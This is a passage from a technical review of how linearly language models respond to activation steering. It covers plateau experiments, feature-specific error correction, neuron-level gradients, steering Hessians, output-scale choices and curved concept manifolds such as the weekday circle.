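Training produces the plateaus. Janiak and colleagues repeated the interpolation with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using Qwen2 models and two sizes of OLMo, an open model family with published training checkpoints. The curves were close to straight in OLMo models with random weights and became sharper as training went on, so training made the response along these paths less linear. The curves were also sharper in larger models. In two-dimensional slices through the activation space of OLMo-7B, the output changes gradually before training, and distinct regions with narrow borders appear later.

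The effect varies between models and layers. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Google's Gemma. When they interpolated after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump near the middle.

Janiak and colleagues also compared stable regions with the small pieces on which a ReLU network is exactly affine. Qwen2's MLP neurons have gates, and a change in a gate's sign roughly corresponds to a ReLU switching on or off. Between the two ends of a path, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, while the path typically crossed only one boundary between stable regions. They conclude that a stable region contains many such pieces. If so, an activation can move much farther than the distance to the nearest edge of its piece before the output changes noticeably.

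However, the count compares only the two ends of each path, so it does not show where along the path the gates switched. These gates are in the last layer, after most of the computation that produces the jump, and many of them may have switched at the jump. Janiak and colleagues describe their evidence about the size of the regions as indirect.

### Which directions leave a plateau soonest

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the edge of a plateau is closer in some directions than in others. In superposition, feature directions overlap, so an active feature also produces small false readings for other features. A network that computes with many overlapping features needs to suppress these false readings without suppressing the real ones. They call this feature-specific error correction. They predict that if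 a model does this, moving an activation along a single feature's direction should take it off the plateau after a shorter distance than moving it along a mixture of two features.

Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. They took the activation a at layer 2, at the last token of a five-token web text, and rotated it by an angle α towards a chosen direction:

a(α) = cos(α)·a + sin(α)·‖a‖·u

Here u is the unit vector along the part of the chosen direction perpendicular to a. The rotation keeps the activation's length constant, so any effect on the output comes from the change in direction. A 30° rotation moves the activation by about half its length.

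Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then ran the remaining layers and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer had moved, taking the median over 30 texts. Small rotations had little effect. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set this threshold at half the largest movement that the less effective direction could produce alone.

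The test concerns mixtures. For each pair they rotated the activation towards many different combinations of the two directions and found the plateau-breaking angle for each. Let x and y be the amounts of the two directions present when the plateau breaks, and x₀ and y₀ the amounts needed when each direction acts alone. They fitted the exponent p in

(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1

With p = 2 this curve is an ellipse, and an even mixture of two equally effective directions breaks the plateau at the same angle as either direction alone. With a larger p the curve bulges outwards, so a mixture needs a larger angle to break the plateau. As p approaches infinity the curve becomes a rectangle, so each direction has its own threshold, which movement along the other doesn't affect.

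The linear approximation also predicts p = 2. If J is the Jacobian of the later activation, a small displacement v moves that activation by Jv, whose squared length is vᵀJᵀJv. This is quadratic in v, so the points where it reaches a given threshold form an ellipse. A p above 2 is therefore a sign of behaviour that the first-order term does not capture. But a p of 2 does not show that the linear approximation holds, because a response can stay flat and then jump at an elliptical boundary.

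Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried six types of direction:

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Difference of means for randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

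The concept directions covered 10 natural languages, 9 programming languages, and 14 contrasts such as gender, wealth and tense. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. MELBO searches for vectors that change later activations as much as possible, and uses no labels. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most.

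The directions from randomly paired texts are the most useful control. Like the concept directions, they are averages of 30 differences between real activations, but the paired texts have no concept in common, and p falls almost to 2. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. Mean p for the concept directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layer, the output measure or the threshold, added vectors instead of rotating, or switched to any of five other models.

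An even mixture of two equally effective directions must go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either direction alone, measured by the sine of the angle. At p = 2.3, close to the median for concept directions, that is only 5% further. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true p is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network whose features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones.

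A linear response can also give a p above 2 if the two directions have partly opposite effects on the later activation. For an even mixture, a cosine of −0.1 between the effects gives a p of about 2.4. But reversing one of the directions would give a p below 2, so accidental overlaps should put pairs on both sides of 2. For a linear response to give a median of 2.30 over 318 pairs, the effects would have to be systematically opposed.

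It is less clear that the plateaus serve to correct errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the plateaus could reflect a more general robustness acquired in training, or a mechanism that returns activations to the activation manifold after a small push away from it. In preliminary experiments, they searched for the directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also found plateaus in a Gemma model, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception, so whether plateaus appear may depend on the version of the model or on how one perturbs it.

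### An accurate approximation that predicts almost nothing

On a plateau the linear approximation can be very accurate and still fail to predict the change that matters. Suppose that the logit difference along a steering direction is

f(s) = 10 / (1 + e^(−4(s − 4)))

This function is almost 0 at s = 0, rises steeply around s = 4, and is almost 10 at s = 8, where the other class begins. Its slope at s = 0 is about 0.0000045 logits per unit. The linear approximation is off by less than 0.01 logits up to s = 2.2, but at s = 8 it predicts a change of 0.00004 logits when the true change is almost 10.

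The length of the linear range depends heavily on the error measure. For an absolute error of up to 0.01 logits, the range is 2.2 units, more than a quarter of the gap, but only because the output barely changes over that distance. For a relative error of up to 10%, the range is about 0.05 units, because even the tiny change near s = 0 is exponential. For steering, the useful comparison is between the change that the slope predicts across the whole gap and the actual change.

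This weakens the suspicion that successful steering is trivial. In Gemma-2-9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations by 30° towards poverty for the prompt "The other day I met someone who", and the model continued with a man too poor to buy food. A 20° rotation towards the feminine end of the gender direction produced a girl with earrings, and a 30° rotation towards a combination of the two directions produced a homeless woman. These rotations move the activation by roughly a third to a half of its length. If such a step works by crossing the edge of a plateau, Taylor's theorem does not explain its success, because the theorem would hold even if the far side of the edge had nothing to do with poverty.

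Such a step shows that the model uses the direction, in Lee and colleagues' sense, but not that the response along that direction is linear. A gradient computed on a plateau may not even identify the right direction, because the relevant slope is so close to zero that small, irrelevant effects can outweigh it.

### Single neurons

In contrast to the plateaus, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, found that most individual MLP neurons affect the output almost linearly. They gave seven models factual questions with one-token answers, such as "[MASK] is the capital of Japan". They shifted the activation of one neuron at a time by −10 to 10, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer (here, "Tokyo"). This range covers most of the values that neurons take in these models. The correlation between the shift and the change in probability was strong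 across the whole range, and stronger for smaller shifts.

Zhao and colleagues call a neuron linear for a given prompt if the absolute value of this correlation is at least 0.95 for shifts between −2 and 2. They call the slope of the fitted line the neuron empirical gradient. They tested 100 random neurons on each of 1,000 prompts (200 prompts for the largest model). Between 92% and 97% of neurons were linear in six of the models (two versions of BERT and four of Llama), but only 65% were in Qwen2.5-7B.

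These results go beyond what differentiability guarantees, because Zhao and colleagues used the same range of shifts for every neuron. But a correlation of 0.95 is a lenient standard. If the response to a shift s is s + cs², the correlation over a symmetric range is still 0.95 when the quadratic term at either end is 64% as large as the linear term. Keeping the error at the ends to 10% would require a correlation of about 0.999.

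Zhao and colleagues describe the relationship as global but explain it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which is local. They give three reasons for this explanation: the correlation falls when the shifts are larger, it falls when more neurons move at once, and it is higher in larger models, where each neuron has less influence. The third reason is the weakest, because they found a smaller share of linear neurons in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (92%) than in the 7-billion-parameter version (97%).

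If the Taylor explanation is right, the fitted slope should also match the gradient from backpropagation. Their absolute values had an average correlation of 0.96, but their signs often differed, and with signs included the average correlation was −0.43. Zhao and colleagues largely corrected this by multiplying the gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation. The chain rule would give exactly this correction if a positive "shift" in their experiments meant moving the activation away from zero rather than always increasing it. In that case, the mismatch would not be evidence against the Taylor explanation.

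The linear approximation gets worse as more neurons are shifted at once. Zhao and colleagues shifted random sets of up to 4,096 neurons, each in the direction that should raise the probability of the correct answer, and compared the actual change with the sum of the predicted changes. With shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation fell as the sets grew but stayed at 0.7 or above. With shifts of up to 2, it was still above 0.5 for 4,096 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and above 0.8 in the smaller BERT model. Even the largest set was only about 1% of the 352,256 such neurons in that Llama model.

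The two sets of results are compatible because the steps differ so much in size. Janiak and colleagues replaced an entire activation with one from another prompt, while shifting one neuron adds a multiple of a single vector to the residual stream. In Llama 2, each neuron changes the answer's probability only slightly. A response that is nearly flat near an activation can still be approximately linear, with a very small slope. Zhao and colleagues' shifts may therefore be well within the linear range and still be weak evidence about what happens halfway to another concept.

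### Where steering stops being linear

Steering experiments use larger steps than single-neuron shifts, and they often find a shape other than a plateau. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question and two prepared answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. They added m times a steering vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B or layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, and plotted the log-odds of the first answer over the second against m.

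For small m, the log-odds changed in proportion to m. At larger values, the curve bent and eventually levelled off. Xu and colleagues also tracked the total probability of the two answers to measure whether the model could still do the task. This total was highest near m = 0 and fell in both directions.

They explain both curves by the activation manifold. Ordinary inputs produce activations on or near it, and the later layers have learned to handle only those. Steering moves an activation along the concept's direction, but it also takes it off the manifold, where the later layers respond less reliably. In their model, the log-odds are

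(am + b)·D(m) + c, with D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/w²)^(−q)

The factor D, called validity, is 1 at m₀, where the steered activation is on the manifold, and decreases on either side. The width w determines how quickly it decreases, and q determines how long the tail is. Positive and negative m have separate values of m₀, w and q.

If b, c and m₀ are 0 and q is ½, the log-odds are am/√(1 + m²/w²). They stay within 10% of the straight line am until m is about 0.48w, and level off at aw for large m. The width w therefore measures the linear range in multiples of the steering vector. Comparing 0.48w with the m needed to change the model's answers would show whether steering stays within the linear range.

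The formula fits well, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings. But it uses up to nine free parameters to fit a smooth curve in one variable, so formulas based on many other explanations of why the curve bends would fit about as well. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence that the formula describes the curve than that the proposed manifold explains it.

The layer perturbed is one likely reason that the response starts out flat in one set of experiments and steep in another. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who worked mainly at layer 2, cite earlier evidence that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the perturbation and the measurement. A logit difference is exactly linear in the final activation, so it has no plateau there. The experiments also measured different outputs. Xu and colleagues measured the log-odds of answers chosen to differ in the concept, while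 the plateau studies mostly measured how far a whole activation moved.

Averaging can also hide plateaus. Suppose the logit difference for each of 100 prompts stays flat and then jumps by 10, at points spread evenly between 0 and 8 units. The average then rises in a nearly straight line, by about 1.25 logits per unit, although the response to each prompt is a step. Xu and colleagues' main plot for Gemma combines ten concepts, so its straight section does not establish that the response to each prompt is linear.

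### Choosing a neighbourhood

Some methods that rely on a local linear approximation estimate how large the neighbourhood should be. In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) did this for models whose activations they could not see, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked a model to classify a text, for example a film review as positive or negative, and to report a probability and five factors, each with an importance weight. They then changed the weights at random by up to a proportion δ, gave the model the new weights and asked for the probability again. They fitted a linear regression to the answers to measure how the reported probability depends on the weights.

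If δ is too large, the surface curves too much for a straight fit, and if it is too small, random variation in the model's answers drowns out the slope. Chen and colleagues estimate the curvature by fitting a quadratic function, and approximate the mean squared error of the linear fit as

‖H‖²δ⁴/36 + σ²/(nδᵈ)

Here ‖H‖ is the overall size of the estimated Hessian, σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of answers, and d is the number of factors. The value of δ that minimises this sum is

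δ* = (9dσ² / (n‖H‖²))^(1/(4 + d))

If the original perturbations went beyond δ*, Chen and colleagues discarded the points outside it and fitted the line again. This raised R², the share of the variance that the linear fit explains, by 0.01 to 0.16, depending on the model and dataset. The fits were still modest, with average R² between 0.16 and 0.42. They attribute this partly to the shape of the surface, which is steep where the model is uncertain and flat where its probability is close to 0 or 1. In the flat areas, as on a plateau, a linear fit can be close to the true surface while explaining little of the variance.

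δ* depends on curvature, but it is not a linear range. With five factors, doubling the curvature halves the linear range but reduces δ* by only 14%. The slope doesn't appear in the formula for δ*, so the relative error at that radius could be large. If the answers contained no noise, δ* would be zero, because the slope would then be best estimated as close to the starting point as possible. The method does not carry over directly to activations because repeated runs of a model from the same activation give essentially the same logits. There is hardly any noise to balance against the curvature, so one has to decide how much error to accept.

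*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how further training changes two behaviours, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). The paper assumes that the log-odds of a behaviour are locally close to a linear function of a few coordinates, computed from the activations of selected MLP neurons. The equation does not specify a radius, but Wang and colleagues estimate the coordinates from a whole population of examples that show the behaviour, so the linear function has to hold across the spread of those examples. "Local" here is closer to "in-distribution", as it was in Tan and colleagues' argument, and Taylor's theorem does not guarantee that the approximation holds at that distance. Wang and colleagues also check how well their coordinates separate examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Good separation would show that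 the behaviour is linearly readable, but the log-odds could still level off or jump well before an activation had moved from one group to the other.

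## How is the curvature of the model's response measured?

Moving an activation step by step measures the model's response along one path. Second derivatives describe the curvature in every direction, but only near the starting point. Researchers have begun to estimate them for language models. A large second derivative can come from the loss function applied to the model's output as well as from nonlinear layers.

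### Curvature along one direction

The directional curvature of a single-number output f at an activation h, along a unit vector v, is the second derivative of f(h + sv) with respect to s at s = 0. It equals v·Hv, where H is the Hessian of f at h. If the curvature is 0.5, the first-order approximation of f(h + sv) is off by about 0.25s² for small s.

In the film-review example, where f(h) = h₁h₂, the directional curvature is 0 along each coordinate, 1 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, and −1 along (1, −1)/√2. A researcher who varied only one coordinate at a time would find an exactly linear response and miss the interaction.

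The two diagonals are the eigenvectors of H, the directions along which H only scales vectors. The scaling factors, 1 and −1, are its eigenvalues. In n dimensions, a Hessian has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and v·Hv is an average of their eigenvalues, weighted by the squared components of v along the eigenvectors. The curvature in any direction is therefore at most the largest absolute eigenvalue in absolute value, and this maximum is the norm in the Taylor bound.

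This worst case can be far from typical. Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 4,095 are each 0.01. The average curvature over random directions is then about 0.034, almost 3,000 times smaller than the worst case. A linear range calculated from the largest eigenvalue would be much too short for most steering vectors.

### Estimating curvature without the full matrix

For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, H has almost 17 million entries. To find the curvature along v, one needs only the vector Hv, which a difference of two gradients approximates:

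Hv ≈ [∇f(h + δv) − ∇f(h − δv)] / 2δ

Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. δ must be small enough that the Hessian barely changes between the two points, but large enough that rounding error stays small compared with the difference between the two gradients. Automatic differentiation can also compute Hv exactly.

Lanczos iteration estimates the eigenvalues of H from products of H with vectors. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by H, removes the part of the result that lies along the earlier vectors, and repeats. After m rounds it has m perpendicular directions, and restricting H to them gives a small m-by-m matrix whose eigenvalues are easy to compute. Estimates of the largest eigenvalues usually become accurate first, because each multiplication amplifies the components that belong to them. Eigenvalues near zero can take many more rounds.

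### The steering Hessian

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, applied this method to steering. They measured how well a steering vector works with the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model's answer begins with a chosen target token. For positive sentiment, the target was a token such as "Great", and for sycophancy, it was one such as "Actually", which often introduces a correction. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector, averaged over prompts.

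The experiments covered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with four behaviours at three layers each, for 36 conditions in total. Each estimate used 12 prompts and 40 Lanczos iterations, and took about 40 seconds on one GPU. The condition number, the largest absolute eigenvalue divided by the smallest, ranged from 50 (sentiment in Qwen at layer 14) to 3,727 (sycophancy in Llama at layer 16).

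These condition numbers depend on when the Lanczos iteration stops. In one of Azizi and colleagues' experimental conditions, the number rose from 766 after 20 iterations to 1,488 after 80, as the estimate included smaller eigenvalues. The true ratio over all 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions could be far higher. More importantly, a condition number measures how unevenly curvature is spread across directions, not how much curvature there is. Dividing the loss by a million would shrink every second derivative by the same factor but leave the condition number unchanged. We therefore can't infer anything about the linear range from the condition number of 3,727 without the eigenvalues and the gradient.

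Azizi and colleagues call the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues sharp directions. They took the ordinary difference-of-means vector and subtracted its component along the 15 sharpest directions. This component accounted for about 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.974 with the original.

They report that this reduces the curvature along the vector by a factor of 1.7 to 12, with a median of 4. But these factors are ratios of the largest eigenvalue to the sixteenth largest, and the curvature along the original vector equals the largest eigenvalue only if the vector points along the sharpest direction. Suppose the ratio is 4 and the sharp component makes up 5% of the original vector's squared length. In units of the sixteenth eigenvalue, the curvature is then at most 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 along the original vector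 and at most 1 along the cleaned vector. The actual reduction could be larger or smaller than 4, and measuring it would take one Hessian-vector product for each of the two vectors.

The behavioural results are stronger evidence that the sharp directions matter. Azizi and colleagues had the models write 50 texts per condition at three times the steering strength used for the Hessian. Removing the sharp component raised the sentiment score at one Mistral layer from 0.67 to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a rerun of the sycophancy test with 200 prompts, removing it raised honesty scores in all ten conditions, by 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1.

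They also steered with the sharp component alone, rescaled to full length, and looked at the first token of the answer. On sentiment, this favoured the wrong token in 60–88% of cases. But in most conditions, vectors projected onto 15 random directions did so in 60–86% of cases, so this test doesn't clearly separate sharp directions from arbitrary ones. On sycophancy in Llama, the sharp component favoured the wrong token in 99–100% of cases, which is harder to dismiss.

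The sharp directions differ from those along which activations vary most. For sentiment at one layer of Qwen, Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 sharpest directions with the first 15 principal components of activations from ordinary text. The average cosine of the angles between the two subspaces was 0.077, about what two random subspaces would give.

### Sensitivity and curvature

The chain rule separates two sources of curvature in the loss. Suppose that the loss ℓ depends on one number z, for example the log-odds of the target token, and that z depends on the step s. The second derivative of the loss with respect to s is

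ℓ″(z)·(z′)² + ℓ′(z)·z″

The first term combines the curvature of the loss with the squared slope of the log-odds. Only the second term contains z″, the curvature of the log-odds.

With a whole vocabulary of logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the same calculation gives the steering Hessian for one prompt (at a steering strength of 1):

JᵀCJ + Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)∇²zⱼ

J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation, and C is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. The model's probability for token j is pⱼ, and yⱼ is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. Azizi and colleagues call the first part the Gauss-Newton term and the second part downstream curvature.

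If a model's logits were exactly linear in the activation, it would have no downstream curvature, but its Gauss-Newton term would generally not be zero. For example, if two tokens are equally likely at s = 0 and the target's log-odds are z = 2s, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its second derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p), where p is the target's probability, so it equals ¼ at s = 0. The steering Hessian there is therefore ¼ × 2² = 1, even though the log-odds are linear in s.

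The steering Hessian can also be zero where the response is curved. If the log-odds are z = 2s + s², then z″ = 2 and ℓ′ = −½ at s = 0, so the downstream term is −1 and cancels the other term.

Along a direction v, the Gauss-Newton term is the variance of the logit changes Jv, with each token weighted by its probability. It is large when a small step changes the logits of likely tokens by very different amounts, and zero when the step changes all logits equally. The term measures sensitivity, so doubling the slope of the log-odds quadruples it. But if the curvature of the log-odds stays the same, doubling the slope also doubles the guaranteed linear range.

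In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add steering vectors to the final layer's activation, and the logits are an exactly linear function of that activation. They measure the effect by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. For a small steering vector, the KL divergence between the steered and original predictions is half the variance of the logit changes. This quadratic dependence on the steering vector comes entirely from the softmax.

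*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to steering at earlier layers. The second-order term of the KL divergence is still half the Gauss-Newton term, with J now the Jacobian of all the remaining layers. At the starting point, the second-order term depends only on the first derivatives of those layers, however curved they are, because the KL divergence is measured from the model's own starting prediction. The formula therefore has pⱼ in place of yⱼ, so every weight on the layers' curvature is pⱼ − pⱼ, which is zero.

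Wang and colleagues used this measure to choose steering directions for three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". For the same change in the verb, their method disturbed other predictions less than a version that weighted all directions equally. The median reduction in KL divergence was a factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 and 2.5 at the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models. Some directions would disturb predictions more than others in a linear model too, so better steering from a matrix of this kind doesn't show that the layers are nonlinear.

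Azizi and colleagues state that the Gauss-Newton term "typically dominates" the steering Hessian, but the decomposition does not prove this, and they do not report the sizes of the two terms separately. Multiplying a vector by J, then C, then Jᵀ would give the Gauss-Newton term's contribution, and subtracting that from the full Hessian-vector product would give the other term's. Averaging over prompts may also increase the Gauss-Newton term's share, because its curvature is never negative, while downstream curvature can be positive on one prompt and negative on another and so cancel.

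If the Gauss-Newton term dominates, a large steering Hessian mostly shows that the output is sensitive, which is weak evidence against a linear response. Azizi and colleagues conclude that concepts may be linearly decodable while their "*steerability* depends on curvature", but most of that curvature would then be sensitivity. They suggest that steering backfires because the Jacobian varies erratically between inputs. That would be a real failure of linearity, since an exactly linear response has the same Jacobian everywhere. But the Gauss-Newton term can be just as large when the Jacobian never changes, so its size cannot confirm their explanation.

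### The choice of output

Whether a response counts as linear can also depend on which output one measures. Let z be the log-odds of one answer over another, and suppose that z rises by exactly 1 for each unit of steering. The probability of the first answer is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its loss is −log p. The second derivatives with respect to the steering strength are as follows:

| Log-odds z | Probability p | Curvature of log-odds | Curvature of probability | Curvature of loss |
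|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0 | −0.080 | 0.105 |

At z = 0 the probability has no curvature, while the loss has the most. At z = −4 both have little curvature, but a linear approximation can still fail over a large step. A step of 8 units from there raises the probability from 0.018 to 0.982, but extrapolating from the initial slope gives only 0.16. For the loss, the same method gives a fall from 4.02 to −3.84, though the loss cannot be negative. For the log-odds, it gives the exact value over the whole step.

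A probability can therefore stay flat and then jump even when the log-odds are perfectly linear. But the softmax cannot explain all of the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found, because they saw the same shape in a logit difference.

Log-odds are better for testing whether the layers respond linearly than probabilities or losses, which add the curvature of the softmax. They are also better than single logits, which can include curvature that doesn't affect the relative probability of two tokens. For example, if two tokens have logits s + s² and −s + s², both logits are curved, but their difference is 2s, which is linear.

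Researchers have to choose the output scale before looking at the results, because any response that rises steadily along a line becomes exactly linear if the scale is relabeled to fit it. For example, if the log-odds at position s along the line were s + s³, a new score could be defined as the value of s that produces those log-odds, and it would be linear by construction. A claim of linearity in log-odds avoids this problem because the scale is fixed in advance.

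The sharp directions also depend partly on the choice of target tokens. For sycophancy at one layer of Llama, Azizi and colleagues replaced the single target token with several tokens for each kind of answer. The new sharp subspace had an average cosine of 0.61 with the old one. They consider this robust, and it is far above chance.

### Second-order bounds in steering papers

To put a number on the Taylor remainder, one has to estimate the second derivatives, as three of the same researchers tried to do in an earlier paper. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, steered models towards shorter reasoning and wanted to keep the KL divergence below 0.001. If a is the length of the first-order logit change per unit of steering, and L bounds how fast the Jacobian changes along the path, then for a steering strength γ

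KL ≤ ¼(aγ + ½Lγ²)²

The term with L comes from the Taylor remainder. Without it, γ could be at most 0.063/a. When a = 1 and L = 1, the term lowers this limit from 0.063 to 0.061, so at such a small budget the limit depends almost entirely on the slope.

To estimate a, they computed one Jacobian-vector product at each of 50 activations and took the median length. To estimate L, they computed one Hessian-vector product at each activation and took the 95th percentile. These estimates do not guarantee the bound. Half of the activations have a larger slope than the median, and L should cover the whole path but was measured only at its starting point. If that point is on a plateau, the curvature there could be tiny even if it is enormous at the plateau's edge. The method did better as a rule of thumb. On one model and one set of mathematics problems, it selected a strength close to the point where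 accuracy began to fall.

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the remainder. They fine-tune a small set of weight changes, called an adapter, for each of three writing styles. The steering vector for each style is the derivative of a hidden activation with respect to its adapter's strength, averaged over prompts. Their Taylor bound uses the second derivatives of the activation with respect to the three strengths, so it covers the error in reproducing the adapters' effect on that activation, but not how the later layers respond to the activation.

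Computing the full bound would take a lot of compute, so during training Kunda and colleagues instead penalise the ratio of the second derivative to the first along randomly chosen combinations of strengths. They also penalise variation in the first derivative between prompts. Steering vectors from the resulting adapters produced the requested styles 46.4% of the time, compared with 42.6% for vectors from adapters that were simply added together. The gain was 9.3 percentage points on one model, but only 1.8 and 0.2 on the other two. Lower curvature may not be the cause of the gain, because the method also adds trained correction matrices. The experiments also measure writing style rather than the size of the remainder.

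Entesari and colleagues can bound their errors without estimating second derivatives of layers, because no layers follow the final activation. They use the largest factor by which the output matrix can stretch a vector. Their quadratic formula for the KL divergence is still accurate only for small changes. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and steering raises the log-odds of one by 4. The formula, half the variance of the logit changes, gives 2, but the KL divergence from the original prediction is 0.60. Here too, the softmax causes all of the error.

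For the larger models, Wang and colleagues hold the Jacobian fixed over several steering steps because recomputing it would take a lot of compute. This shortcut is accurate only if the Jacobian changes little over those steps, which means the model's response must be approximately linear within a fixed radius. Comparing the Jacobian's effect on the steering vector at the first and last steps would test this directly.

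*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with fine-tuning by expanding one MLP to first order. It gives the error for steering as O(‖Δh‖²), where Δh is the change in the activation. This is the bound from Taylor's theorem, with the constant left unspecified. On average, the trained steering came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. That result does not show that the remainder is small, because training adjusts an intervention according to its actual effect, including whatever the first-order expansion leaves out.

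## How curved are the sets of activations that encode a concept?

The steering Hessian and the other second derivatives describe how the later layers respond to an activation. The set of activations that encode a concept can also be curved, even if the later layers are exactly linear. Suppose a model encodes the hour of the day as a point on a circle, h = (cos θ, sin θ), and the later layers output h₁. This output is linear in h, so the response has no curvature. But adding a fixed vector doesn't always make the hour later, because the direction that means "later" at noon is the opposite of the one at midnight. The curve or surface on or near which a concept's activations lie is called the activation manifold. Here it is a circle, and its curvature is a property of the encoding.

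### Tangents, chords and geodesics

Suppose that a model encodes temperature along an arc of a circle with radius 10. The tangent at a point is the straight line that touches the arc there and runs in the same direction. (A surface has a tangent plane, and a k-dimensional manifold has a k-dimensional tangent space.) A step of length s along the tangent misses the circle by

√(100 + s²) − 10

which is 0.05 for a step of 1 and 4.14 for a step of 10. For small steps the gap is close to s²/20, so it grows with the square of the step, like the remainder in Taylor's theorem.

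The tangent also turns along the arc, by one radian (57 degrees) over an arc length of 10. A short step in the original direction there raises the temperature only 54% as much as it did at the starting point, since the cosine of 57 degrees is 0.54. After a quarter of the circle, the same step has no first-order effect, and on the far side it lowers the temperature.

A chord is the straight segment between two points, and a geodesic is the shortest path between them that stays on the manifold. On a circle of radius 10, two points 10 apart along the arc have a chord of 9.59, so the geodesic is only 4% longer, but the tangent turns by 57 degrees between them. Adding half of the difference-of-means vector to one point gives the middle of the chord. That midpoint is 1.2 from the arc in this case, but for two points on opposite sides of the circle it is the centre, which is 10 away from every activation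 the model produces.

Mathematicians distinguish intrinsic curvature, which can be detected from distances within the manifold, from extrinsic curvature, which is how the manifold bends in the surrounding space. A circle has no intrinsic curvature, because it can be cut and straightened without stretching. A sphere has intrinsic curvature, which is why every flat map of the Earth distorts distances. A single direction cannot capture the shape of either one, so extrinsic curvature is what matters for the linear representation hypothesis.

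An invertible linear change of coordinates keeps a straight manifold straight, but it can change how sharply a curved one bends. For example, it can squash a circle into a long, thin ellipse, which is nearly straight along its sides and bends sharply at its ends.

### Days of the week

The best-known curved encodings are circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. It found that the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, and so do the months. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for modular addition, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

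On a perfect circle, neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, so the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday differ in direction by 154 degrees (a cosine of −0.90). Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday's activation moves it off the circle and slightly back towards Wednesday. The seven steps from each day to the next add up to zero, so the average "one day later" vector is also zero, as is the difference of means in the film-review example.

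Whether this counts as a linear encoding depends on what one requires:

| Requirement | Does a circle of weekdays meet it? |
|---|---|
| Position along one direction gives the day's place in the week | No |
| All seven days lie in a two-dimensional subspace | Yes |
| A linear probe can recognise each day | Yes |
| Adding one vector turns every day into the next | No |
| Multiplying by one matrix turns every day into the next | Yes |

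If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a unit circle with Monday at (1, 0), Monday's neighbours have a first coordinate of 0.62. The probe h₁ − 0.8, where h₁ is the first coordinate, is therefore positive only for Monday. The matrix that maps each day to the next is a rotation by 51.4 degrees. But if we number the days from 1 to 7, the best affine function of the two coordinates explains only 66% of the variance in those numbers.

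Lee and colleagues count the weekday circle as a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis. Yet they also paraphrase Park and colleagues' subspace form as requiring only that all pairs share a subspace, and a plane satisfies that. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, adopt a "multidimensional" hypothesis, adapted from Engels and colleagues, under which the circle is an ordinary case. It writes an activation as

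ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

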